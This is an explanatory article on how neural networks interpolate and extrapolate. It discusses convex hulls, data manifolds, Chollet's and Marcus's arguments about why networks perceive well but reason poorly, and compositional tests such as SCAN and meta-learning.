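# Interpolation, extrapolation and the gap between perception and reasoning in deep learning

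## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a neural network?

Interpolation means working out an answer for a case that lies between known cases, and extrapolation means doing so for a case beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites early definitions by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener, who in the 1940s used extrapolation to mean predicting a signal's future from its past, and interpolation to mean filling in its value between two observations.

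Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that fits large neural networks to examples. These networks became good at recognising images and speech years before they could reason reliably, and one explanation is that perception mostly calls for interpolation while reasoning does not. How far that explanation holds depends on what it means for a new case to lie "between" the training examples. Researchers use the word in at least five senses, and the same case can count as interpolation in one sense but not in another.

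### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, called weights. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* starts with a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. In the first layer, each of 512 units multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The second layer takes weighted sums of those 512 outputs and turns them into ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network has about 407,000 weights, counting the constants.

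Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and a procedure known as gradient descent improves them. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the network's probabilities are on a batch of training images. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

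new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

The textbook's example uses a refinement of this rule, with batches of 128 images and five passes through the training set. The network's learning consists entirely of about 2,300 such steps.

After training, the network labels 98.9% of the training images correctly, and 97.8% of the test images, which played no part in the fitting. The test figure matters because it measures generalisation, which is success on new cases. Success on the training cases doesn't guarantee it. D2L's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a network that only does well on its training cases to a student who memorises the answers to past exams and may freeze at a new question. If someone shuffles the labels on the digit images, so that they no longer relate to the images, a network can still memorise them, and training lowers the loss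 on those images but not on new ones.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard statistical account. The true risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a case picked at random. Its empirical error is the share of training cases it mislabels, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. For the digit network, the gap is about one percentage point if we treat the test images as representative of all future ones. The account assumes that training cases and new cases come independently from the same probability distribution, which is a substantial assumption. New cases that satisfy it are called in-distribution. This is one sense in which a new case can be "within" the training data, and it doesn't involve geometry.

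### What counts as between

Interpolation and extrapolation are easy to tell apart when each example is described by a single number. If a network has trained on objects of sizes 1 to 4, an object of size 2.5 requires interpolation and an object of size 6 requires extrapolation. The distinction is less clear when each example is described by two or more numbers.

The most lenient geometric test considers each feature separately. A new case counts as interpolation if every feature falls within its training range. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, used roughly this idea for picture puzzles whose shapes vary in size and shade. To test interpolation, they trained on every second value and tested on the skipped values. To test extrapolation, they trained on the lower half of the values and tested on the upper half.

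A stricter test uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A new point z lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

z = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1

Balestriero and colleagues use this definition, as does *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which reports in a footnote that a search found no earlier definition in the machine-learning literature. People had also used "extrapolation" loosely, for strong generalisation of any kind. The hull is precisely defined, but it is only a rough guide to how hard a case is to predict. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that a case just outside the hull, close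 to known cases, may be easier to predict than one inside it where the training cases are sparse. They still expect cases outside to be harder in most practical situations.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) divides out-of-distribution cases using the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of cases that can occur under it. Test cases may be out-of-distribution merely because familiar kinds of case appear in new proportions. They may also fall outside the training support, and the paper counts only this as extrapolation. This includes out-of-combination cases, whose parts each occurred in training but never together.

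### A grid with one cell left out

Suppose the training examples vary in two features with four values each, which makes 16 combinations. Training includes 15 of them equally often (●) and omits one (○). The grid is labeled so that it can be read with either numbers or categories.

| | 1 / circle | 2 / square | 3 / triangle | 4 / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / blue | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 / red | ● | ○ | ● | ● |
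| 3 / green | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 4 / yellow | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Let the rows be sizes and the columns levels of brightness. The missing case has size 2 and brightness 2. It is the midpoint of the training cases (1, 2) and (3, 2), so it lies inside the hull.

Now suppose the rows are colours, the columns are shapes, and the missing case is a red square. Numbering the colours from 1 to 4 would impose an arbitrary order, so programmers commonly give each category its own switch, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. Each case becomes a list of eight numbers, four for colour and four for shape, and the red square is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). For a weighted average of training cases to equal this list, its red switch must be 1, which is possible only if every case given any weight is red. By the same reasoning, each of those cases must also be square. Training contains no red squares,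 so the red square lies outside the hull, even though training included three red things and three squares.

The same argument applies to any cell of the colour-and-shape grid. Lists of switches are corners of a many-dimensional cube, and each corner lies outside the hull of the others, a fact that Balestriero and colleagues also use. With numbers, whether an average can reach the missing cell depends on which cell it is. If the missing cell had been size 4 and brightness 4, no average would have reached it, because no other cell is both that large and that bright. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues build their tests of composition by cutting out a corner in this way, and use "interpolation" only for gaps within the range of a feature.

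Switching between numbers and categories changes the classification under the hull definition but not under the other two. Both missing cases are interpolation by the range of each feature, since every value occurred in training, and extrapolation by distribution, since the omitted cell had probability zero. Red and square each have probability 3/15, yet together they have probability 0, which makes the red square a clear out-of-combination case. How a model handles it depends on what the model has learned. According to *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a model of colour and shape jointly will give the red square a probability near zero, while a model that treats them as independent multiplies the two separate probabilities, which here gives 1/25.

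The coding can matter in real experiments. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) studies a language model that does arithmetic on pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. One of its tests of extrapolation holds out every pair in which both numbers are from 32 to 95. Coded as pairs of values, these cases are in the middle of the range, well inside the hull of the training cases, but coded as strings of 0s and 1s, they all lie outside it. A second test holds out the 4,096 pairs whose digits most resemble a chosen pattern, so the held-out pairs are close together as strings but not necessarily as numbers.

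### Handwritten digits and the data manifold

For photographs, which have no tidy grid of features, the most influential idea of "between" is different. A 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 levels of grey can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Almost all of these look like static. Those that look like handwriting make up a tiny fraction, which *Deep Learning with Python* describes as highly structured. A slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and any digit can be turned into any other through a series of intermediate images, each very close to the one before.

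A curved surface like this inside a larger space is a manifold. It has fewer dimensions than the space around it and looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. The manifold hypothesis is that all natural data lie on such surfaces. According to the hypothesis, images of digits vary in only a few ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size, even though each has 784 pixels. Chollet's textbook extends the hypothesis to faces, voices and natural language. It is easier to accept for images and sound, which vary continuously. Text is a harder case, at least until a network has converted the words into numbers, because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

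Interpolating along the manifold is different from averaging pixels. The pixel average of a 3 and a 7 lies inside the hull by definition, but it usually shows both digits faintly overlaid, which puts it off the manifold. Conversely, if the training points are scattered around a circle, a new point from the same circle is on the manifold and in-distribution, yet it falls outside the hull unless it exactly repeats a training point, because the straight lines between training points cut across the circle's interior. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses this example to explain why high-dimensional data require extrapolation, in the hull sense, even when the distribution has not changed.

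The hull test can also be applied inside the network, to the outputs of its units. These outputs are called activations, and the space they form is the latent space. A new image may lie outside the hull of the training images as pixels but inside it as activations. A case can also lie between the training cases on some underlying quantity but outside their hull in latent space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, illustrates this with two units that have bell-shaped responses to a single quantity x. For example, suppose the first unit outputs e^(−x²), which peaks at x = 0, and the second outputs e^(−(x−1)²), which peaks at x = 1. Training cases at x = 0 and x = 1 produce the activations (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). A new case at x = 0.5 is inside the hull along x, but it produces the activations (0.78, 0.78), which are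 outside the hull in latent space because they are off the straight line joining the training activations (the midpoint is about (0.68, 0.68)). Bonnasse-Gahot and Balestriero's group disagree on whether image classifiers work inside the hull, largely because they disagree on which space to measure in.

### The other meaning of interpolation

Deep learning theorists also use "interpolation" in another sense. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) defines it as fitting the training data exactly, including any noise. A network that does this is in the "interpolation regime". The term describes how closely the network fits its training data, regardless of where a new case lies.

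Large networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. Statisticians traditionally took an exact fit as a sign that a model had memorised noise and would predict badly. Large networks have enough weights to fit the data exactly in many ways, so their performance on new cases depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever leads the training procedure to one exact fit rather than another.

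A network can interpolate in one sense but not the other. The digit network above mislabels about 1% of its training images, so it is not in the interpolation regime, but a new digit can still lie between the old ones. An example of the reverse is the language model that Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider in *Position*, which is trained on strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. Even if the model matches that distribution perfectly on both training and test data, a user can prompt it with "abaa", which has probability zero in training, and the perfect fit doesn't determine what the model will write next.

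### Perception tasks and reasoning tasks

A perception task maps raw sensory input to a label or description, such as naming the digit in a picture or transcribing a spoken sentence. A reasoning task requires deriving an answer by combining facts or rules, usually in several exact steps, as in long multiplication or a proof. Both definitions leave out interpolation and extrapolation. If reasoning were defined as extrapolation, the claim that networks struggle with reasoning because it requires extrapolation would be circular.

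Both reasoning and perception tasks can be used to test interpolation and extrapolation. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) includes interpolation tests, which cover the types of mathematics question in the training set, and extrapolation tests, which exceed the difficulty of the training questions. In perception, Schott and colleagues test extrapolation by training networks on small and medium-sized objects and testing them on large ones.

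Many tasks also mix perception and reasoning. Barrett and colleagues modelled their puzzles on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that shows a three-by-three array of pictures with one missing and asks which of several candidates (here, eight) completes it. Making out the shapes is easy for a person, and the hard part is finding the rule, for instance that the number of shapes goes up along each row. Barrett and colleagues tested networks on new puzzles of the same kinds as in training, so the test required no extrapolation in the distributional sense. A simple convolutional network, a design that works well on images, still did only marginally better than a network that was given the eight candidates without the rest of the puzzle. A network with a component for comparing the pictures pair by pair did far better.

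## Why might perception be interpolation and reasoning not?

The fullest statement of the argument comes from François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras. He set it out in May 2017 in an essay, the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*, and at more length in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had reached a similar view in the 1990s from experiments on much smaller networks, and other researchers have since spelled out the part about reasoning. Assembled from these sources, the argument runs:

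1. Natural sensory data lie on smooth, low-dimensional manifolds, which large training sets sample densely.
2. A neural network is a smooth curve fitted to its training points. Its answers are reliable near those points and unreliable far from them.
3. Reasoning problems are discrete and combinatorial, so no training set samples them densely.
4. Therefore networks do well on perception tasks and badly on reasoning tasks.

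### Why dense sampling matters

Premise 1 combines the manifold hypothesis with the condition that the training data cover the manifold closely. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet calls this dense sampling and thinks it matters most near the boundaries between categories, where a slight change to an image can change its correct label.

A case with one variable shows what density buys. Take a curve whose second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends, never exceeds M in size. Join known points on the curve, spaced h apart, with straight lines. Between two neighbouring points, the line misses the curve by at most

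Mh²/8

so halving the spacing cuts the worst possible error to a quarter. Now extend the last line a distance t beyond the final point. The worst possible error there is

Mt(t + h)/2

With points one unit apart, the limit on the error is M/8 between points but 55M ten units past the last one, which is 440 times as large. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but any method that relies on smoothness alone has the same problem.

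Low dimension matters because it makes dense sampling practical. A grid with ten values in each direction needs 1,000 points in three dimensions, but 10⁷⁸⁴ in the 784 dimensions of the digit images. If digits vary in only a few ways, the 60,000 training examples can cover them fairly well.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes in similar terms the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It trained on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, and its designers filled gaps between these examples by adding shifted, mirrored, brightened and darkened copies. He considers speech recognition similar because many recordings map consistently onto a limited set of sounds.

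### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Chollet calls the curve smooth because gradient descent needs slopes, so the network must compute a function that has them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that the function isn't quite smooth in the most common design. Each unit outputs either its input or zero, as in the first layer of the digit network described earlier, and the switch between the two makes a kink. Such a network divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so the function is continuous but has creases where the regions meet.

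Continuity alone doesn't rule out exact logic. For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, two of these units can compute "one or the other but not both" without error:

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Chollet similarly concedes in *Deep Learning with Python* that a continuous curve can, to some extent, represent a discrete program, because a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of discrete points. He still thinks most programs have no practical equivalent in a network, or none that it could learn through training. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other half of premise 2, about what networks learn.

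Chollet calls what deep networks achieve local generalisation. A network that tells cats from dogs can handle a new camera angle or new lighting because its training pictures varied in those ways. He contrasts this with extreme generalisation, in which people adapt to a new kind of situation with little or no new data. His example is landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn which settings work, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few attempts.

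Data alone don't determine what any learner, human or machine, should predict for unfamiliar inputs. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asks what should go with 7 if 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Most people would say 7, but the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the examples equally well. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) likewise treats extrapolation to arbitrary tasks as ill-posed, and tries to make progress by using the structure that related tasks share. The dispute is about whether networks have an inductive bias towards the rules that people want.

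### Marcus's training space

Marcus specified exactly where the reliable region ends for networks whose inputs are on-off features. A new case lies inside the "training space" if every one of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, and outside it otherwise. He informally equated being inside with interpolation and being outside with extrapolation. This is the lenient, feature-by-feature test, which counts the earlier red square as interpolation.

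In a small example from *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a learner receives the strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the answer, and then has to respond to 1111. No training string ends in 1, so 1111 is outside the training space, whereas a string such as 0110 would be inside it because each of its digits occurred in the same position during training.

In a 1998 experiment, Marcus trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 strings, it copied them correctly. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it changed the final 1 of odd numbers to 0. For example, given 15, it would output 14. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults whom Marcus tested informally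 on a five-digit version consistently copied the whole string.

The training procedure explains the result. After each example, a weight leaving an input unit changes by

learning rate × error signal × activation of the input unit

For even numbers the last input is always 0, so the product is 0 and the weights leaving that unit keep their random starting values. The weights into each output unit are adjusted using only that unit's own error, so nine output units can learn to copy without helping the tenth, whose correct answer in training was always 0. Training on more even numbers would not change this. Training on a different task first didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all ten digits and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it still failed to reverse the odd ones.

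This is the most rigorous part of the case, but its scope is limited. Marcus's claim was about learning, since the same network could represent the copying rule if someone set its weights by hand. The claim applies to designs in which each weight is trained independently. Convolutional networks reuse one set of weights across the whole image, and Marcus accepts that they can therefore recognise an object in a position where it never appeared during training. He adds that this solves only one class of problems. Still, it shows that changing a network's design can change how far it generalises beyond its training data.

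Marcus was fairly cautious about which tasks require generalizing outside the training space. He thought that some motor skills might stay inside it, and perhaps reading, if researchers found the right way to encode words. Kinship and grammar seemed to him to require going outside it, because anyone who understands "sister" can apply it to a family they have never met. In the networks of the time, each new person or word needed its own input unit, which had played no part in training.

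### Problems without helpful neighbours

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues state premise 3 most clearly in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024). They write that inputs in tasks such as arithmetic and logic are usually discrete and combinatorial, so the data "may not necessarily" lie on a well-sampled, low-dimensional manifold. This is also true of text to some extent, but most strings of letters are not sentences, whereas almost any string of digits is a valid number, so arithmetic has far more cases to cover. The inputs may also vary in length, and the answer may depend on many steps at once. This motivates their study of what networks do with cases missing from training, which is the subject of their theorem.

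There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers to add, counting those with leading zeros, and 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. The number of pairs wouldn't matter if similar sums had similar answers, but as strings of digits the answers are often very different. For example, 4998 + 1 is 4999 and 4999 + 1 is 5000, so raising one digit of the input by one changes every digit of the answer.

The extreme case is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so the most similar training examples always give the wrong answer for a new string. Marcus quotes the computer scientist David Touretzky as saying that when nearby inputs do not give nearby outputs, the training set has to include almost every possible case.

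Chollet reports in *Deep Learning with Python* that a Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, reaches very high accuracy on addition after hundreds of thousands of examples but still makes occasional mistakes. He takes this as a sign that it has interpolated between examples instead of learning to carry. He also puts the accuracy of language models that don't run code at about 70%, a figure newer models have exceeded. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus draws the same distinction more generally, between approximating a function and learning it.

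Sorting is Chollet's other main example. A network can learn to put five numbers in order, but it needs a great deal of data and still makes occasional mistakes, and to sort ten numbers it has to train again on even more data. A few lines of ordinary code will sort a list of any length. The network has the advantage with handwritten digits. Chollet estimates that a programmer who tried to recognise them by counting closed loops and finding centres of mass might write thousands of lines to reach 90% accuracy. The small network described earlier was more accurate without any such rules.

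The contrast in these examples depends on how the problem is encoded. If the inputs to an addition problem are two magnitudes instead of two strings of digits, the sum is a smooth function, and a single unit with both weights set to 1 computes it exactly for numbers of any size. So the discreteness comes partly from the notation, and premise 3 needs the further assumption that the network won't find a representation in which the problem becomes smooth.

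In the doctoral thesis *Learning Representations for Reasoning*, Zhu (2024) attributes the slow progress in reasoning to a need for "much more complicated generalization" than perception requires. Zhu argues that new perception problems are mostly interpolations of old ones, while new reasoning problems are usually extrapolations, which involve composition, factorisation, abstraction or substitution.

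Much of the thesis deals with knowledge graphs, which store facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as a person and a prize joined by "won". A question may require following several of these links, and the number of possible chains multiplies with each link. With 100 kinds of relation, there are a million different three-link chains. Zhu also describes giving GPT-4 an arithmetic problem and a kinship problem with the same underlying structure, since both ask where a given path ends. GPT-4 solved the arithmetic problem but failed the kinship problem, although it knew the relevant facts about families. This is only one pair of questions to a model from 2023, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

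### Two kinds of abstraction, usually mixed

Chollet's examples rest on a broader theory about comparison. Someone who finds many beetles in a garden can group them by overall resemblance and form a typical example of each group. They can then put a new beetle in the group whose typical example it most resembles. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction in *Deep Learning with Python*. It is continuous and approximate, it requires a lot of experience, and he thinks it underlies perception and intuition.

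Chollet thinks reasoning and planning rest on what he calls program-centric abstraction, which compares things by checking whether some part of them has exactly the same structure. A programmer does this when noticing that two pieces of code do the same job, even though they may look quite different. This kind of abstraction can work from as few as two examples. In Chollet's view, deep learning is very good at value-centric abstraction but has "basically no ability" to produce the program-centric kind.

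Chollet qualifies this picture heavily, writing that almost everything people do combines the two. Recognising the objects in a scene involves some reasoning about how they relate to each other, and a mathematician looking for a proof is guided by a vague sense of where it is going. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a defence of neural networks, also holds that mathematical thinking goes beyond manipulating symbols. Chollet describes the two kinds of abstraction as more of a spectrum than a pair of opposites. He suggests that the set of all useful programs may resemble a continuous manifold, in which case a network could learn an intuition for where to search it.

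The boundary looks even less firm in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011), which proposes that reasoning could mean "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". Logical deduction fits that description, but so do much simpler operations. Bottou's main example is a system that reads printed pages. One component learns to cut a line into characters, another to identify a single character, and a third to judge which sequences of words are likely. Together they work out what the page says, a question that none of them learned to answer alone.

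Reading a printed page is usually classified as a perception task. Bottou concludes that simply connecting trained parts is continuous with full logical inference, and he recommends building reasoning up gradually from the simple end. His definition of reasoning isn't circular, since it doesn't mention interpolation. It requires the arrangement of the trained parts to be new, even though every character on the page may closely resemble the training examples.

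### A tendency or a limit?

People who accept the argument can mean different things by it. The weak claim is that perception tasks tend to fall within the range of the training data and reasoning tasks tend to fall outside it, which explains part of the difference in performance. Zhu makes this claim, qualifying it with "mostly" and "usually", and so does Marcus when he writes that there is "as yet" no general solution. Freeborn calls the idea that networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly a folk theory, but thinks it is likely right if extrapolation means leaving the data manifold.

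The strong claim is that scaling up will never remove the limit. In the Keras Blog essay, Chollet wrote that programming, scientific method, long-term planning and algorithmic manipulation of data were out of reach for deep learning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He added that even with millions of examples, a model could not learn to read a description of a software product and produce the code. The 2025 textbook still calls the main failures inherent to curve fitting. It cites as evidence that these failures persisted as models grew by four or five orders of magnitude, and that scores hardly rose on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test adaptation to new tasks.

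Several of the 2017 predictions have failed. Language models now write working software from plain descriptions. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model has disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. Chollet himself changed his assessment in December 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. He credited it with an ability to adapt to novel tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

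In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet reconciles this with the strong claim by distinguishing fixed networks from those that adapt at test time, for example by searching through possible solutions, writing out a chain of thought or training further on the problem at hand. He now applies the limit to networks "on their own", without such adaptation.

That is a substantial retreat. A model that writes a chain of thought uses the same fitted weights at every step and feeds its own output back in. If this is enough for reasoning, then the obstacle was having to answer in a single pass, not fitting a curve. Chollet partly allows for this when he says that recurrent networks, which apply the same transformation in a loop, are slightly less limited than networks without a loop. He could reply that the reasoning happens in the search and the network only guides it, but then we can infer little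 from the strong claim about what systems built on networks can do.

Other versions of the strong claim are narrower from the start. Zhu writes that training on the whole internet can't fix GPT-4's shortcomings, but attributes them to missing inductive biases and proposes networks that have those biases. One of these, Ultra, was trained on three knowledge graphs and then answered questions about 40 others. It equalled or beat the best existing methods on 32 datasets, even though the graphs contained unfamiliar entities and relations. If Zhu is right, the limit applies to particular designs, and better ones can overcome it.

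Marcus still makes his argument, but in a less precise form. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he applies it to models that reason in writing, and says that networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. In his 1998 version, the boundary between the two was exact, because he could list every feature value in the training set. Nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the internet, so the newer version is harder to refute.

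### How evidence could count against the argument

Premise 1 is empirical, and its weak point is the word "dense", for which Chollet gives no threshold. Without one, it would be easy to treat every success with photographs as proof that the sampling was dense enough. A fair test has to measure coverage separately from accuracy, for example by removing a range of camera angles from the training images and checking whether performance drops for those angles. If networks did just as well across wide gaps, dense sampling would not explain their success at perception.

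The continuity in premise 2 follows mathematically from how people build networks, but the claim that networks' answers become unreliable far from the training data is empirical. A network that learned to sort five numbers and then sorted ten would be a counterexample, as would one that copied odd numbers after training only on even ones. But if a programmer had built the rule into the design, the result would show only that people can supply the missing inductive bias.

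For premise 3, the number of possible sums or chains of relations is easy to calculate, but whether a training set covers them densely depends on the space in which one measures. Researchers could examine the activations of a network that had learned addition from strings of digits. If those activations arranged numbers by magnitude, similar problems would again have similar answers, and a modest sample might provide dense enough coverage.

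Supporting this conclusion requires matched comparisons, because perception and reasoning tests differ in many ways besides their distance from the training data. If the argument is right, networks should reason well within the range of their training data and perceive badly outside it. Some evidence already goes against the first prediction. The simple convolutional network of Barrett and colleagues did poorly on picture puzzles from its own training distribution, and Marcus cites a network that failed at parity inside its training space. The clearest test of the strong claim would be whether a larger network, trained on the same kinds of problem as a smaller one and answering in a single pass, could solve held-out cases that the smaller one could not.

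## What do composition, factorisation, abstraction and substitution require?

Zhu's claim that new reasoning problems are usually extrapolations rests on four operations: composition, factorisation, abstraction and substitution. Each is a way of getting from familiar cases to an unfamiliar one. In controlled tests of these operations, researchers train a network from scratch on examples generated by a program, so they know exactly what the training data contain. They then test it on a held-out split, a set of cases of a particular kind that they excluded from training. The operations overlap, so most tests involve more than one.

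### The systematicity argument

These tests go back to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They held that human thought is systematic, because anyone who can understand one sentence can understand others with the same parts. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) gives the example of a child who learns to "skip" and can then understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice". A system with explicit rules can do this automatically, since its rule for "twice" applies to any verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this systematicity and are therefore not plausible models of the mind.

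Connectionists, who model the mind as a neural network, replied in two main ways. Some doubted that human thought is as rule-like as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others accepted that the simplest networks were limited but thought more sophisticated designs could be systematic. Early experiments were inconclusive. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) cites a 1998 finding that networks could not always reproduce new pairs of items, but also later findings that some networks behaved systematically when predicting language.

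According to *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that learning by association can't guarantee systematic behaviour, not that such behaviour is impossible for a network. Their argument is therefore hard to refute with test scores, because a network that scores 99% shows only that systematic behaviour is possible.

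### Composition

Composition means joining known parts or operations in an arrangement that did not occur in training. Someone who can double a number and can subtract 3 from a number can also do one after the other. The order matters, because starting from 5, doubling first gives 7 and subtracting first gives 4.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this. It has 20,910 commands in a toy language of 13 words, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means two jumps, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. Longer commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after".

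Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. An answer counts only if every action is correct. With six possible actions, a random guess at a sequence of 24 is right about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ attempts.

When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random, with 80% for training, the best network got 99.8% of the new commands right. With only 4% of the commands in training, one network got about 93% of the rest right. The new commands were less new than they seem, because even when training included just 2% of the commands, every test command without an "and" or "after" still occurred in training, eight times on average, either alone or as half of a longer command.

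For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on all 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which take from 24 to 48. Every word in the test had occurred in training, so the test requires extrapolation only in length. The best network got 20.8% right, partly because it stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the correct length, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, ranging from 96% for commands that take 24 actions to 23% for those that take 48.

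Changing the training method helps somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares training a model to imitate correct answers with rewarding it for correct results. Rewards worked better on the length split, but accuracy still fell as the answers got longer.

In a 2023 study, Lake and Baroni tried a bigger change, meta-learning, in which a network practises learning new tasks. They trained the network on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, instead of on one fixed language. In each episode, the network had to work out the answer to a new command from up to 14 examples. Its weights stayed fixed during testing. The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no built-in rules.

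Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, using invented words and coloured circles. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating something three times, "dax fep" meant three red circles. People answered 80.7% of the new commands correctly, while guessing would get 2.8% of the two-circle answers right and fewer of the longer ones. The most systematic network from ten training runs averaged 82.4% when it sampled its answers, and 100% when it always gave its most likely answer. Its sampled score was close to people's partly because its training data included human-like errors at roughly the rate people made them.

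The same method had a 100% error rate on the SCAN length split. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, even if the command is unlike the examples in that episode. The network can therefore extrapolate within an episode, but only because it is interpolating, in the distributional sense, among grammars.

Willkomm and colleagues retrained this network in 2026 and examined what the test measures. It scored 95.2% on 2,000 new commands from 200 new grammars. But 178 of those grammars combined rule types in ways that had occurred in training, so the main novelty was which word had which meaning. Accuracy also fell from 98.4% on two-word commands to 64.5% on eight-word commands, although both lengths were within the training range.

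Willkomm and colleagues' most revealing test used two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that preserves it. The network received examples of each rule and of the two together, but it failed every command that applied the reversing rule, then the order-preserving rule, then the reversing rule again. When it received the inner and outer steps as separate questions, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. About 80% of its wrong answers matched the result of applying the reversing rule three times. A version trained without human-like errors failed in the same way, so those errors were not the cause.

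The lengths, the types of rule and the episode as a whole were all within the training range in this test. Chains of rules were fairly rare in training, where 76.5% of commands used at most one rule, so thin coverage may be part of the explanation. But the network had no trouble with three reversals in a row. The result shows that a network can apply each of two rules correctly without being able to combine them. It doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody has tested them on these chains.

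### Factorisation

Factorisation means splitting a case into independent parts that can each be learned separately. Suppose a shop charges these prices for painted tiles, and the price of a red square is unknown:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 3 |
| Red | 6 | ? |

If each price is an amount for the colour plus an amount for the shape, we can write it as f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Changing from blue to red adds 2 to the price of a circle, so it must also add 2 to the price of a square:

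f(red, square) = f(blue, square) + f(red, circle) − f(blue, circle) = 3 + 6 − 4 = 5

The amounts for blue and circle cancel out, leaving u(red) + v(square), which is the price of the red square. This red square lies outside the convex hull of the training cases when each colour and shape has its own switch. Its price is still easy to calculate because each price is the sum of an amount for colour and an amount for shape, a structure that the hull test doesn't use.

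The fraction of prices needed falls quickly as the number of features grows. In a grid of four colours and four shapes, seven well-chosen prices determine all 16. Ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations, but 91 well-chosen prices are enough.

The formula assumes that the two amounts add up. If the shop charged extra for red squares in particular, the answer would be wrong, and the three known prices would not reveal the error. A larger grid makes the assumption easier to check. With 15 of the 16 prices known, seven are needed to work out the amounts and the other eight can be used to test the pattern, although the missing price could still be an exception.

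*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* describes a test for people and networks in which an object's colour and shape together determine a location. The scoring gives no credit for reusing the location of the most similar training object, so it distinguishes this shortcut from using both colour and shape.

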